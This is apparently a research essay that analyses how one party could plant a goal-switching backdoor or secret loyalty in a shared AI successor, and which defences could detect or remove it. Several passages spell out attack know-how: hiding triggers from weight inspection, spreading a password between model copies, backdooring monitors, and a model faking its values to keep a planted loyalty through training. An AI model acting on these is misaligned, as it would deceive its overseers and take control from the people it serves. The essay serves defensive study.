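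Ordinary language models offer some support for this. The reader who proposed the bluebell code phrase noted that someone can tell a capable model whom to serve and when to act using only a prompt. A general model might therefore treat some text as a trigger even if nobody had planted a backdoor. People who write *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, search for such text.

A could search for a text that makes the finished successor abandon the compromise. If A found one and kept it secret, A would have a trigger without having tampered with the weights, so inspecting them for tampering could not reveal it. However, no cryptography would protect this trigger. B could run the same search, and both rivals would have reason to train the successor to resist any such text they found.

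### Experiments with cues that change a model's aims

The experiments closest to a goal switch come from Owain Evans's research group. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless details from Adolf Hitler's life, such as a taste for Wagner. No single detail identified Hitler, and his name did not appear. The model began to answer as Hitler, even on subjects the training data never mentioned. In another version, it did this only when a question asked for an answer in a special format, and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant.

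Another of their experiments reversed a model's stated aims. The researchers trained it on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film, where the machine protects people. When they told the trained model that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set, it adopted the goals of that film's Terminator, which is a killer. They call this an *inductive backdoor* because the model had inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it already knew, so an auditor who read every training example would have found neither.

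In a merger, this would defeat B's plan to look for the trigger in the training data. A could supply examples of the successor treating both sides fairly, all set in circumstances that differ in one respect from those A is targeting. B would approve them, and the successor might infer that other rules apply when that one respect changes. Nobody has tried this with two rivals' goals, and the Terminator experiment relied on a famous story to supply the rest of the pattern.

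Training can also accidentally make a broad change in behaviour depend on a cue. Training a model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, sometimes makes it hostile or deceptive on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training so that the model links the bad behaviour to it. With all three, the models could appear aligned in standard tests but were as broadly misaligned as untreated models in contexts resembling the original harmful data.

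These results show that a cue can control a model's general conduct, not just one reply. They also suggest that learned triggers are imprecise. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that harmless prompts, and even prompts asking for the opposite behaviour, could bring the suppressed behaviour back. It found that this effect was stronger when a prompt brought the model's internal activity closer to that in the original training context. B would know those contexts from the shared training record and could search for triggers near them.

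*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives further examples of leakage, including a quirk that OpenAI trained into one persona and that then appeared throughout a deployed model. Lamerton and Roger measured leakage in their simple backdoor, in which an odd sentence made a model declare love for a politician. After about 1,000 training examples, the model also made the declaration on 21% of inputs without the trigger. The share fell to 1% after 16,000 examples. At that rate, about 300 random tests would probably reveal a misfire. A signature has no such problem, but A would have to get the signature-checking machinery past white-box inspection.

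Adding clean data does not necessarily help B. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites forthcoming work in which diluting the corrupted data with clean data strengthened some backdoors. A plausible explanation is that the clean examples teach the model more precisely when to behave normally.

Kwon does not think conditional personas settle the matter, because playing Hitler when a question has a certain format is very different from reasoning strategically on behalf of a principal, which involves weighing opportunities and the risk of discovery over a long period. The reader who raised these experiments replied that "an assistant secretly loyal to a certain party" is also a persona and seems no harder to learn than Hitler, but conceded that only an experiment could decide this.

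*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers indirect evidence. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B adopt 15 historical personas. After fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the intended person 98.4% of the time and scored 87 out of 100 for sharing that person's outlook, but its internal representations of what is true did not shift to match. This supports Kwon's view that a model can play a part convincingly without a deeper change.

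A would not mind that result, however, because A wants the successor to keep an accurate picture of the world and change only whom it serves. If the successor acted for A in every decision, B would lose just as much whether its loyalty was deep or performed. But a performance might not last through years of planning, and this experiment did not test whether it would.

The same study supports the idea that familiarity with the principal makes the switch easier, and a shared successor would know A extremely well. When the researchers placed 32 facts about a person in the conversation, without any training, the model adopted that person's identity about half the time on average. It did so 80–100% of the time for famous people and never for some obscure ones.

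A also needs the successor to adopt U_A rather than a similar goal. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* warns that a model trained to serve one dictator might learn to support authoritarian governments in general, although it reports little evidence so far that this would hold an attacker back. When Lamerton and Roger left out training examples about other politicians, the model's misplaced loyalty went mainly to figures politically similar to the intended one. Their more carefully trained models avoided this, but acted on the loyalty less reliably in conversations unlike their training data. A would have only one chance to use its trigger, and could not test it under real conditions beforehand.

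### From trigger to control

A working goal switch is useless to A until the trigger reaches the successor. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hostile intelligence service has corrupted a widely used coding model, and insiders at companies that use the model later slip a passphrase into the files it works on. A could deliver a trigger more easily in a merger, because Dai's plan has each rival transfer all its information to the successor. A could leave a signed message in its archives, where it would look like any other string of random characters.

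The timing is harder, because B might notice the change and go to war if the successor read the message before B had handed over its resources. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two cues at once, so that it stays inactive in the developer's tests. A could likewise require both a signature and clear signs that the transfer was complete. This works only if the successor can judge those signs correctly in a situation it has never faced.

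The new goal must then persist after the successor can no longer see the trigger. The formula for π assumes that the successor checks its whole history, but present language models read a limited amount of text at a time. Once that text no longer includes the trigger, such a model could return to the compromise goals. It might even discover what it had just done and try to repair the damage. A successor serving A would foresee this and could prevent it by copying the trigger into its notes, or retraining itself to serve A permanently, before the trigger disappeared.

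If many copies of the successor are running, one converted copy controls only its own share of the work. In one of Davidson's scenarios, an insider puts a password into a company's code or its models' standing instructions. Models that read the password pass it on to others until most are "infected". The infected models then tamper with the development of later models to make them loyal without a password.

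A digital signature would not slow this spread, because each copy can forward the original message unchanged. If every converted copy converted one more each hour, one converted copy would become more than a million in 20 hours. The rivals could slow the spread by restricting what copies can send one another, though copies that manage a shared economy would need to exchange a lot of information.

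Later models matter because today's system will probably not be in charge when the stakes are highest. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how an executive could order an AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal, with each generation then doing the same to the one after it. A whole workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Davidson thinks such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

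For the attack to succeed, any remaining safeguards must also fail. Davidson points out that an attacker could use a password on the monitoring models that might otherwise report the attack. If the monitors were copies of the successor, the trigger that converted it would convert them too. A separately built monitor would avoid this weakness, but A might corrupt that as well. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content. The backdoor reduced the classifier's performance so little that attack tests could miss it. The rivals would therefore need to check the monitor's training as carefully as the successor's.

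Kwon sees a secret loyalty's need to spread as an opportunity for defenders. A secretly loyal model can help its principal in too many ways for anyone to watch for them all. But it cannot pass on its loyalty without affecting how people or AIs build the next model, so defenders can concentrate on the places where that happens, such as the training data and code for new models. Kwon adds that this approach fails if the loyalty has already reached the models doing the watching.

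This argument is weaker for a shared successor. Kwon sets aside systems so capable and independent that they could take control without first spreading their loyalty, reasoning that the earliest dangerous cases probably won't be like that. But a successor that already holds both rivals' resources would be that capable and independent, and it would run its own development with neither rival left to watch. The rivals could still give a separate system the power to block changes to the successor, and Kwon's argument suggests that this system should watch retraining and the creation of new models most closely.

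### Whether the successor would remove the sabotage

Suppose A has planted a goal switch and no trigger has arrived. V(h) is then 0, so the successor sincerely pursues the compromise goals. If B asks whether it is loyal to A alone, it can honestly say no, and a perfect reading of its thoughts would confirm the answer. A successor with a persistent hidden goal would have to deceive B to pass the same test.

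This difference affects what each successor would do about the sabotage in it, although this is an inference from how the two kinds work. By definition, no policy does better than π_C by the compromise goals, so switching to π_A can never improve the outcome by those goals and will usually worsen it. A successor that suspected a goal switch would therefore have reason to remove it.

Whether the successor would care if A took over depends on the exact form of the compromise. In the running example, the equally weighted sum is 50 however the successor divides the resources, so a successor that maximised only this sum would not care. It would care if the even division were itself one of its goals, or if each side valued extra resources less the more it had.

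Suppose the successor weights both sides equally, and each side's utility is the square root of its share of 100 units. An even split then scores √50 ≈ 7.07, while a takeover by A scores 0.5 × √100 = 5, a loss of 29%. If the successor thought there was a 10% chance that a trigger existed and would reach it, it would give up almost 3% of its expected score to remove that risk. The rivals can therefore strengthen its motive to do so by how they write the compromise.

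The successor may not be able to act on this motive directly. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) defines *backdoor self-awareness* as a model's ability to name its own trigger when the prompt does not contain it, and reports that one kind of fine-tuning was not enough to produce this ability. If the backdoor checks for a signature, the successor might find that check in its weights but still could not produce a trigger. It could, however, cooperate with efforts to screen its inputs or rebuild it, even if it never learned whether A had cheated.

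A successor with a hidden goal has the opposite motive. In the earlier example of a patient successor, A would end up with 80 units if the goal survived and 50 if someone replaced the successor with an honest one. Protecting the goal is therefore worth 30 units to A, and the successor would resist any change that threatened it. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a planted loyalty needs this resistance. If an attacker plants one in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the last three months might erase it unless the model preserves it, for instance by pretending to have the values its trainers want.

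The same post suggests that planting the loyalty at the end of training would avoid this problem, but notes that developers keep updating their models after release. It leaves open whether defenders could train a model to resist having a loyalty planted in it. A successor that sincerely held the compromise goals might resist without special training, since a new loyalty to either side would conflict with those goals.

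A could also try to make the successor protect the trigger, for example by making it reluctant to examine itself. But that reluctance would be active all the time, so B could look for it in ordinary tests, and A would lose some of the secrecy that made the trigger attractive.

All of this assumes that the successor does not know about the trigger. The bluebell prompt describes a different arrangement, in which the model already has a persistent hidden goal, loyalty to its principal, and is waiting for a signal to act on it. Such a model has reason to protect both the goal and the signal, and its thoughts about the signal could expose it before the signal comes. Training might produce either arrangement, and A may not be able to tell which one it has planted, since both kinds of model respond to the trigger in the same way.

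The successor also won't work to preserve a backdoor it doesn't know about. If it builds a replacement from scratch before any trigger arrives, it will try to give the replacement the compromise goals, and the backdoor may disappear unless it lies in data that the replacement inherits. A successor with a hidden goal would deliberately pass that goal on. A therefore has reason to make the trigger arrive soon after the hand-over, while a successor with a hidden goal can wait for a better opportunity. Once the trigger arrives, the successor serves A and has reason to protect its new goal, so the best time to enlist its help against the sabotage is before then.

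## Detecting a trigger in use, and removing one without finding it

Runtime detection could catch a backdoor that B failed to find in the finished successor. Once A sends the trigger, it is one of the messages the successor receives, so detecting it requires judging only that message.

In Dai's plan, B has shut down by then, so it would have to leave behind a *guard*, a separate system that checks each message before the successor reads it. The theory of such guards covers simple functions, so applying it to a successor with goals is an inference.

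### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe runtime detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models in the game answer every input with 0 or 1. ARC suggests this is less restrictive than it looks, because one can read a larger model's output one bit at a time. Both players know the class F of functions the model could be, such as all the functions a given network could compute with different weights.

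1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses the distribution D of ordinary inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a sabotaged function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, and may disagree with f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger x*.
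5. The defender says which of the two it has received. It can read the function's full description and collect the function's answers to as many random inputs as it likes.

The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins at least that often against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would always win. Suppose two versions of a successor differ only in their reply to one message: one approves a payment to A, and the other refuses. If A picks both versions and the message, A can call either version the honest one, and nothing in the versions contradicts this. If the message is instead drawn at random after A has fixed the honest version, the sabotaged version must be the only one prepared for it.

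The order of the moves matters for the same reason. Suppose each function returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x* before choosing f could make x* the input on which f returns 1, and have f* return 1 on some other random input. The attacker would then be removing an oddity from the honest function at x* instead of adding one. The defender would always receive a function and an input on which it almost certainly returns 0, and could only guess.

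### Rarer triggers are easier to catch

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve a confidence of at most

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε)).

The symbol Θ hides a constant factor, and VC(F) is the VC dimension of the class F, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, rules that approve any payment below some limit have VC dimension 1, because some approve a given payment and others refuse it, but none approves a large payment while refusing a smaller one. Rules with both a lower and an upper limit have VC dimension 2, because they can label two different payments in all four ways, but with three, none can approve the smallest and largest while refusing the middle one.

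A class of networks with a trillion weights might have a VC dimension of roughly a trillion. If the hidden constant is 1 and ε is 10⁻¹⁵, the product of ε and the VC dimension is 0.001, and the defender's best confidence is 99.9%. If ε is 10⁻¹², the product is 1 and the defender can do no better than a coin toss. The full proof puts the constant between about ½ and 15, so the best confidence when ε is 10⁻¹⁵ is between 98.5% and 99.95%.

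A low ε therefore hides a backdoor from random tests before the hand-over, but makes its trigger easier to recognise in use afterwards. In this example, B could run about 3 × 10¹⁵ tests to look for differences with a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, if it could recognise them, and leave anything rarer to the guard.

The defence that proves the theorem works by relearning and voting:

1. Draw at most 1/(5ε) ordinary inputs and record the suspect function's answers.
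2. Train a new copy on those answers alone, and ask it about the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat this many times with new samples.
4. Raise the alarm if more than half of the copies disagree with the suspect function.

Each sample is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of missing every input on which f and f* differ. A copy trained on such a sample gets only answers that match f, so it tends to predict f's answer on the trigger. In the vote, these copies outweigh those trained on contaminated samples. In the 10⁻¹⁵ case, each copy would train on about 2 × 10¹⁴ inputs and err on at most 0.5% of new ones.

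If ε is too large for the VC dimension, the attacker can choose inputs for which knowing some of the function's answers doesn't help predict the others. Changing the function's answer on x* then produces a function that looks just as natural as the original, so the defender can't tell the two apart with any amount of relearning.

The copies take a lot of computation, because the proof requires about 920 of them to push the risk from contaminated samples below 1%, and its learning method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that takes less computation. It draws one function at random from those close to the suspect one, with closer functions more likely, and compares the two answers. The guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. A rough version could vary the existing weights instead of training from scratch, and they consider it more promising for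 real backdoors.

The theorem doesn't cover a signed message, because A makes it on purpose and D would almost never produce it. The method might still work, because copies trained on unsigned messages have had no chance to learn what a signature does. They would probably treat the signed message like any other, and so disagree with a successor that had just switched sides. With other kinds of trigger, however, A could look for an input on which relearned copies tend to make the mistake A wants.

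### What a guard can do in reasonable time

A practical defender has to run in polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues show that any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from random examples is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast learning method to make its copies.

Some defences need no learning. A *decision tree* applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 40 tests deep receives about one input in a trillion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in a billion reaches that depth. Suppose f and f* differ on no more than 2⁻⁸⁰ of inputs. The depths that the trigger reaches in the two trees must add up to at least 80, so if it reaches a shallow leaf in the honest tree, it must reach a deep one in the sabotaged tree. The guard only has to flag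 inputs that go unusually deep, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*, because it examines how the model arrived at its answer. A mechanistic defence for neural networks would be very valuable to B, but building one is difficult even for logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor that a single input triggers. Even on that input, every component receives only common combinations of signals, so a guard watching for rare combinations would miss the backdoor. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form exposes the oddity, which suggests that a guard might have to reorganise a model before monitoring it.

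*Polynomial-size circuits* are a class of programs about as expressive as neural networks. If one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, no polynomial-time guard for these circuits can do noticeably better than a coin toss, even though f and f* differ only on the trigger.

The attacker starts with a function whose answers look random but come from a secret key. After learning x*, the attacker makes a *punctured* key, which gives the right answer everywhere except on x* and reveals nothing about the answer there. The sabotaged program contains the punctured key and a wrong answer for x*, and obfuscation hides that x* is handled separately. A guard can see the program's answer on x*, but the right and wrong answers look equally plausible to anyone without the full key.

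With the full key, the guard could compute the right answer. ARC takes this as a sign that knowing how a model was produced may make detection feasible even when the model is obfuscated, and proposes a variant of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's computation. Secure joint construction would let B see much of that computation. It would help less if A prepared poisoned data in private and brought only the finished data to the joint work.

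### Models that choose their own moment

The relearning defence seems poorly suited to the model ARC worries about, which nobody has sabotaged but which behaves well only until it finds clues that training is over. The defence relies on the trigger being randomly chosen, so that resampling avoids it, but this model works out for itself when to defect. A new copy trained on its answers might also acquire the same disposition, since ordinary learning produced it in the original.

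Other ways of finding a more "normal" version of the model may have the same problem. A model that reasons about its goals and situation uses a general strategy that covers many cases, so training methods that favour simple, general solutions may favour it over a model that is simply honest. Christiano and colleagues place more hope in mechanistic defences, though they had few examples to build on. If a guard could recognise the internal process by which a model concludes that it has an opportunity to act on a hidden goal, it could watch for that process whatever the input looked like.

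These objections apply to a waiting hidden goal that A plants in a successor. They apply less clearly to a goal switch, because A's signature check doesn't require judging the situation and nothing would lead a new copy to develop it again.

### Correcting answers without looking for errors

B could also try to remove backdoors from every successor without first checking whether it has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that for some tasks this removes backdoors that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. *ServeGuard* (2026) also moves from detection to defence because of the undetectability results.

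Their introductory example is a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. P gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and calls P three times:

C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The random number cancels out, since (x + u) + (y − u) = x + y. With n = 100, x = 30, y = 50 and u = 64, the inner calls should return 94 and 86. Their sum is 180, and dividing by 100 leaves the correct answer, 80, as the remainder.

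All three calls are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%, which is worse than the 85% from calling P directly. But a direct call returns the same answer every time, so repeating it doesn't help if 30 + 50 is one of the bad inputs. The masked version uses different inputs on each run, so a majority vote over 101 runs is right about 99% of the time, and a vote over 1,001 runs is wrong less than once in a trillion.

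A saboteur would choose where to put errors. It could corrupt every sum that begins with 30, which is only 1% of inputs when n is 100. The call P(30, +, u) would then fail for every u. The paper's stronger methods avoid this by choosing each question so that, taken alone, it looks like a random ordinary input. A model that is right on nearly all ordinary inputs will then usually answer it correctly, wherever the errors are.

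Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove such results when the correct answers come close to one of three kinds of function:

- **Linear functions.** Suppose land is worth 3 units a hectare, but a backdoor makes the model value a 40-hectare plot at 500. The method asks about other plots, perhaps of 10 and 20 hectares, gets 30 and 60, and extends the line to reach 120. It repeats this with other plots and takes the median. The number of questions does not grow with the number of input coordinates.
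- **Polynomials.** For a polynomial of degree d, the method asks about d + 1 points on a line through the input and fits a curve to the answers.
- **Fourier-heavy functions.** These are sums of simple yes-or-no patterns in which every pattern present has substantial weight. They include functions that depend on only a few input bits, and shallow decision trees. Any accurate model must contain the same heavy patterns, so the method reads the list of patterns from the suspect model and measures their weights on trustworthy data.

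The calculation can amplify small errors. If the model's estimate for the 20-hectare plot is 61 instead of 60, the extended line gives 123 for the 40-hectare plot, so an error of 1 becomes an error of 3. In the basic linear method, the amplification is roughly proportional to the number of input coordinates. For polynomials, it rises steeply with the degree.

In the defendability game, the attacker chooses the distribution, but the trigger is random. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, the attacker doesn't control the distribution or the correct answers, but may choose any input to corrupt. The removal theorems therefore fit a deliberate trigger better, but they need a task with a suitable structure. If the answer to one input doesn't help predict the answers to others, the suspect model is no more useful than a table of examples, and cleaning it takes about as much work as learning the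 task again.

### When there is no correct answer to restore

The removal theorems require an accurate model, and B can check accuracy only by comparing the model's decisions with correct ones. The rivals have no record of correct decisions for their successor, and many plans may serve the compromise goals about equally well.

With equal weights, the compromise value of an outcome is 0.5·U_A + 0.5·U_B. This is linear in the two utilities, so if a component of the successor received both utilities and returned this value, self-correction could repair a few corrupted valuations. But B could replace that component with one line of code. The hard part is predicting what a plan will lead to and how much each side would value the outcome, and no removal theorem covers that.

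The security definition in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* is more flexible than its theorems. It requires a cleaned model's behaviour to follow a distribution that the defender chose in advance, whichever accurate model went in, so a saboteur's choices have almost no influence on the result. The cleaned model need not match the truth exactly, and the defender may choose the distribution that honest training would have produced. Two rivals could therefore adopt this standard without agreeing on the right answer to any particular question, but nobody has a way to meet it for systems of this kind that costs less than training another successor.

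If the rivals can afford several successors, they can combine them. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method for tasks with many acceptable outputs. It takes k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. One model, picked at random, proposes an output, and every model reports how likely it would have been to produce the same one. The method accepts the proposal with probability

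(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

The method tries up to R times and abstains if every try fails. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, and nobody has to define "unsafe" beforehand. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the k models.

Suppose A and B each train one version of the successor, so k = 2 and s = 1. After a trigger, A's version assigns 90% probability to a plan that hands everything to A, and B's honest version assigns it 0.1%. With R = 10, the pair adopts the plan at most 1% of the time.

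With only one safe version, this protection lets the sabotaged one force the pair to abstain, which helps A whenever A prefers inaction. Even honest language models may overlap so little that they often abstain, and the guarantee covers each request separately, not harm that builds up over many. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an adversary who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method, and proposes excluding models that appear unsafe for a given task. With two versions, excluding one would leave the other running unchecked.

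### Noise and shared randomness

B could also have the guard disturb each input slightly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse *input smoothing*, which runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and averages the results. For outputs between −1 and +1 and noise of size σ, the averaged model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ)·‖x − x′‖,

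where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. If σ is 40, a change of length 1 can move the output by at most about 0.1. This holds even for a malicious model. Whether the averaged model stays accurate depends on how smoothly the right answers vary, and more noise costs more accuracy.

An attacker who knows σ can make the trigger much larger than the noise, or use error-correcting codes so that a signature survives the noise. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that a saboteur can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that averaging over it returns the wrong answer. Ordinary accuracy tests would not detect this because the neighbourhood is such a small share of all inputs.

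For a successor that reads text, the closest equivalent might be to paraphrase every message, which would break an ordinary signature. But A's archives would also contain account numbers, program code and measurements that the successor needs unchanged, and a signature could be hidden among them.

The rivals can use joint randomness earlier, while they are still building the successor. A and B each choose a long string of random bits and commit to it, as if sealing it in an envelope. They then open both strings and combine them, writing 1 wherever the strings differ and 0 wherever they match. If A's string starts 101 and B's starts 011, the result starts 110. As long as B's bits are random and A cannot see them before committing, the result is random whatever A chose.

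Either side could still refuse to open its envelope after seeing the other's, so the rivals need a rule for that case. They must also prove that the training used the agreed bits, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take much more work than the training. The method offers little protection if one side supplies expertise as well as computation, since that side could sabotage the model through its design or data.

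### Goal switches and persistent hidden goals compared

| Defence | Against a goal switch | Against a persistent hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning and voting | May flag the trigger | No input stands out, and the copies may learn the goal |
| Self-correction | Repairs isolated changes in tasks with the right structure | Reproduces a consistent tilt |
| Input smoothing | May break a trigger smaller than the noise | Leaves the goal in place |
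| Joint randomness | Blocks triggers hidden in the random numbers | Stops A from picking a favourable run |
| Consensus sampling | Limits a takeover if one version is clean | Reduces the tilt if one version is clean |

Self-correction shows the difference most clearly. Suppose the successor secretly values outcomes at 0.8·U_A + 0.2·U_B. This function is as linear as the honest one, so extrapolating from any two of its answers gives a third with the same tilt. An outcome worth +10 to A and −30 to B still scores +2 instead of −10. The removal theorems assume a model that is already accurate on most inputs. This one is not, but B could discover that only by comparing the model's valuations with trustworthy ones.

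Relearning has the same weakness. If the hidden goal affects the successor's ordinary decisions, copies trained on those decisions learn it too, and their vote matches the successor's decision. If the goal is dormant, the copies might still learn it from answers that look harmless, as the second model in Phantom Transfer learned a bias in favor of the United Kingdom.

Consensus sampling does better because it compares versions of the successor instead of looking for a strange input. Suppose that in close cases A's version favours A with probability 55%, while B's honest version favours each side equally. The method weights each result by the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. A then wins about 52.6% of the cases the pair decides, so roughly half the tilt remains. If A hid its goal in the training data that both versions share, the comparison would not help.

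A guard against a goal switch has to be almost perfect, because a single missed trigger may be enough to cause the switch. If the guard caught 98% of triggers and A left 100 different ones in its archives, the probability that at least one would get through is about 87%, assuming independent misses. False alarms also matter, because a guard that wrongly stopped one ordinary message in a thousand would stop a billion out of a trillion.

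Repeated use can expose some backdoors. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that its undetectability tests cover a single snapshot of a model, whereas in practice the key holder adds the same fixed offset to many inputs. A guard that kept a log might notice the pattern. A dishonest company selling loan approvals would run that risk with every customer, but a rival that planted a trigger to switch the AI's goals would need it to work only once.

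## What the trigger-holder gains over the rival

A goal switch lets A decide whether and when to take over the shared successor, whereas a successor with a persistent hidden goal makes that decision itself. Control over the timing is useful to A only if A still exists, and in Dai's plan both rivals shut down after the hand-over. The value of a trigger also depends on what B does, since B knows that backdoors are possible and can still choose to fight.

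Nobody has studied this choice for a shared successor. The closest work covers secret loyalties at single developers, secret weapons, and the causes of war. Applying it to two rivals who merge is an inference.

### The two kinds of sabotage as assets

| | Goal switch | Persistent hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | A chooses, or leaves a message that sets the moment | The successor chooses |
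| **New orders later** | Possible if the trigger also makes the successor obey | Possible only if the successor can recognise A |
| **What A needs after the hand-over** | A way to deliver the trigger | Nothing |
| **Exposure before use** | Traces in the weights or training data | The same traces, plus the successor's decisions and reasoning |
| **If the planted goal is wrong** | A can hold the trigger back | A cannot call the goal off |

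A trigger resembles a financial option, which gives its owner the right to make a trade without any duty to make it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the planted goal is what A intended, which would give A all 100 units in the running example, and a 40% chance that it is subtly wrong and leaves A with nothing. A hidden goal is then worth 60 to A. A trigger that A uses blindly is also worth 60. But if A could learn beforehand which case it was in, it would use the trigger only in the good case and otherwise keep its honest 50, for an expected

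0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80.

The freedom to hold back is therefore worth up to 20. A might learn something by watching how well the successor understood A's wishes in its ordinary work, but only if A survived the merger in some form. A signed message left in A's archives would take effect whatever A might have learned.

A saboteur runs a serious risk of planting the wrong goal, because planting the right one requires solving a version of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that attacker and defender can both lose. B loses if the successor has any hidden aim, and A loses too unless that aim is exactly the one it tried to plant.

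According to the same post, many attackers would accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover in exchange for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence. In the running example, A would refuse that gamble because a 10% chance of 100 units is worth 10, while an honest merger is worth 50. The merger discourages sabotage by giving A something to lose, but this works less well on a rival that gets little from sharing. Dai's paperclip-making AI gains nothing unless it controls 60% of the universe, so it would value an even split at zero and take the gamble, unless B had offered it a fair lottery.

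A shared successor should also be easier to direct toward A's goals than an ordinary model. The post lists questions that a loyal AI would face about its principal, such as whether to follow the principal's instructions or values, and which version of those values counts if they change. Two rivals have to settle many such questions openly when they write down U_A for the compromise, so A could reuse the answers.

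### Proving that an order comes from A

An AI can serve A's interests in two ways. In the post's example, a principal cares about animal welfare. One AI promotes animal welfare because its principal wants that, and would act differently if the principal's wishes changed. Another cares about animal welfare regardless of what the principal wants. Only the first is secretly loyal in the post's sense.

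If A is an AI with a fixed utility function, it may be content with a successor that just maximises U_A. If A is a group of people, their wishes will probably change, and they would want a successor that keeps consulting them. That successor must be able to tell A's messages from everyone else's, and the post describes three ways it might do so:

- **Passwords.** The successor treats a particular string as evidence that A is speaking.
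- **Knowledge probes.** The successor asks for information that it believes only A has.
- **Recognition.** The successor identifies A from subtle habits of writing or details of context that are hard to fake.

With each of these, B can expose the sabotage before the hand-over by impersonating A and seeing whether the successor's behaviour changes. The post suggests that defenders could make the impersonation convincing by training the model on invented documents, editing its written reasoning, or altering its beliefs directly.

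Joint construction should make this easier for B. To check an answer that only A knows, the successor needs some record of the answer, and B has seen the training data. B has also negotiated with A at length, so it would have plenty of A's writing to imitate.

A digital signature blocks most of these approaches, since B cannot forge one. But if B found the part of the successor that checks signatures, B could edit an isolated copy so that every message passed, then watch what the copy did. A could make this harder by hiding the check or by requiring further signs that the hand-over was complete, which B would also have to fake.

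A successor with a hidden goal that takes no orders has no commands to authenticate, so B gains nothing by impersonating A. However, A cannot correct the successor later. A could instead have the successor pursue U_A by default and accept signed corrections, but this design would be constantly exposed to detection, like any hidden goal, and would also need a backdoor's mechanism for verifying commands.

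### How much suspicion a merger can survive

B does not need to find a trigger for the possibility of one to matter. Let p be the probability, in B's judgement, that A has planted a trigger, and q the probability that a planted trigger works. A working trigger leaves B with nothing, so an equal merger is worth

50(1 − pq)

to B. War is worth 40, so B refuses when pq is above 0.2. If B is sure that any trigger would work, a 21% suspicion is enough to stop the merger.

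A could rescue the deal by offering B a larger share. If the agreement gives B a share s, B accepts when s(1 − pq) is at least 40, which means

s ≥ 40/(1 − pq).

At pq = 0.25, B needs about 53.3 units, which leaves an honest A with 46.7, still more than it would get from war. An honest A will never accept less than 40, so B can get at most 60. B needs exactly 60 when pq = 1/3, so if pq is any higher, no division satisfies both B and an honest A.

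Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, so that pq is 0.4. B now needs 66.7 units. An honest A would be left with 33.3 and would rather fight. A trigger-holder would happily sign, because it expects

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 33.3 ≈ 86.7.

If A accepts these terms, B should conclude that A has a trigger. B's expected gain then drops from 40 to 0.2 × 66.7 ≈ 13.3, and B should withdraw the offer. Economists call this *adverse selection*, where the terms that would compensate B for the risk attract only the partners B most needs to avoid. The merger fails even if A is honest, and both sides lose the 10 units they would have gained.

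A careful saboteur would therefore bargain as hard as an honest rival, since giving way too easily would reveal how little it cared about the agreed division. When pq lies between 0.2 and 1/3, both types of A accept a somewhat smaller share, so B learns nothing from the acceptance.

The thresholds depend on how bad the war would be:

| Units a war destroys | Each side's expected result from war | B refuses an equal merger above | No honest deal is possible above |
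|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | pq = 0.10 | pq = 0.18 |
| 20 | 40 | pq = 0.20 | pq = 0.33 |
| 60 | 20 | pq = 0.60 | pq = 0.75 |

Rivals who face a ruinous war can tolerate a great deal of suspicion, and a saboteur would gain most from such a merger.

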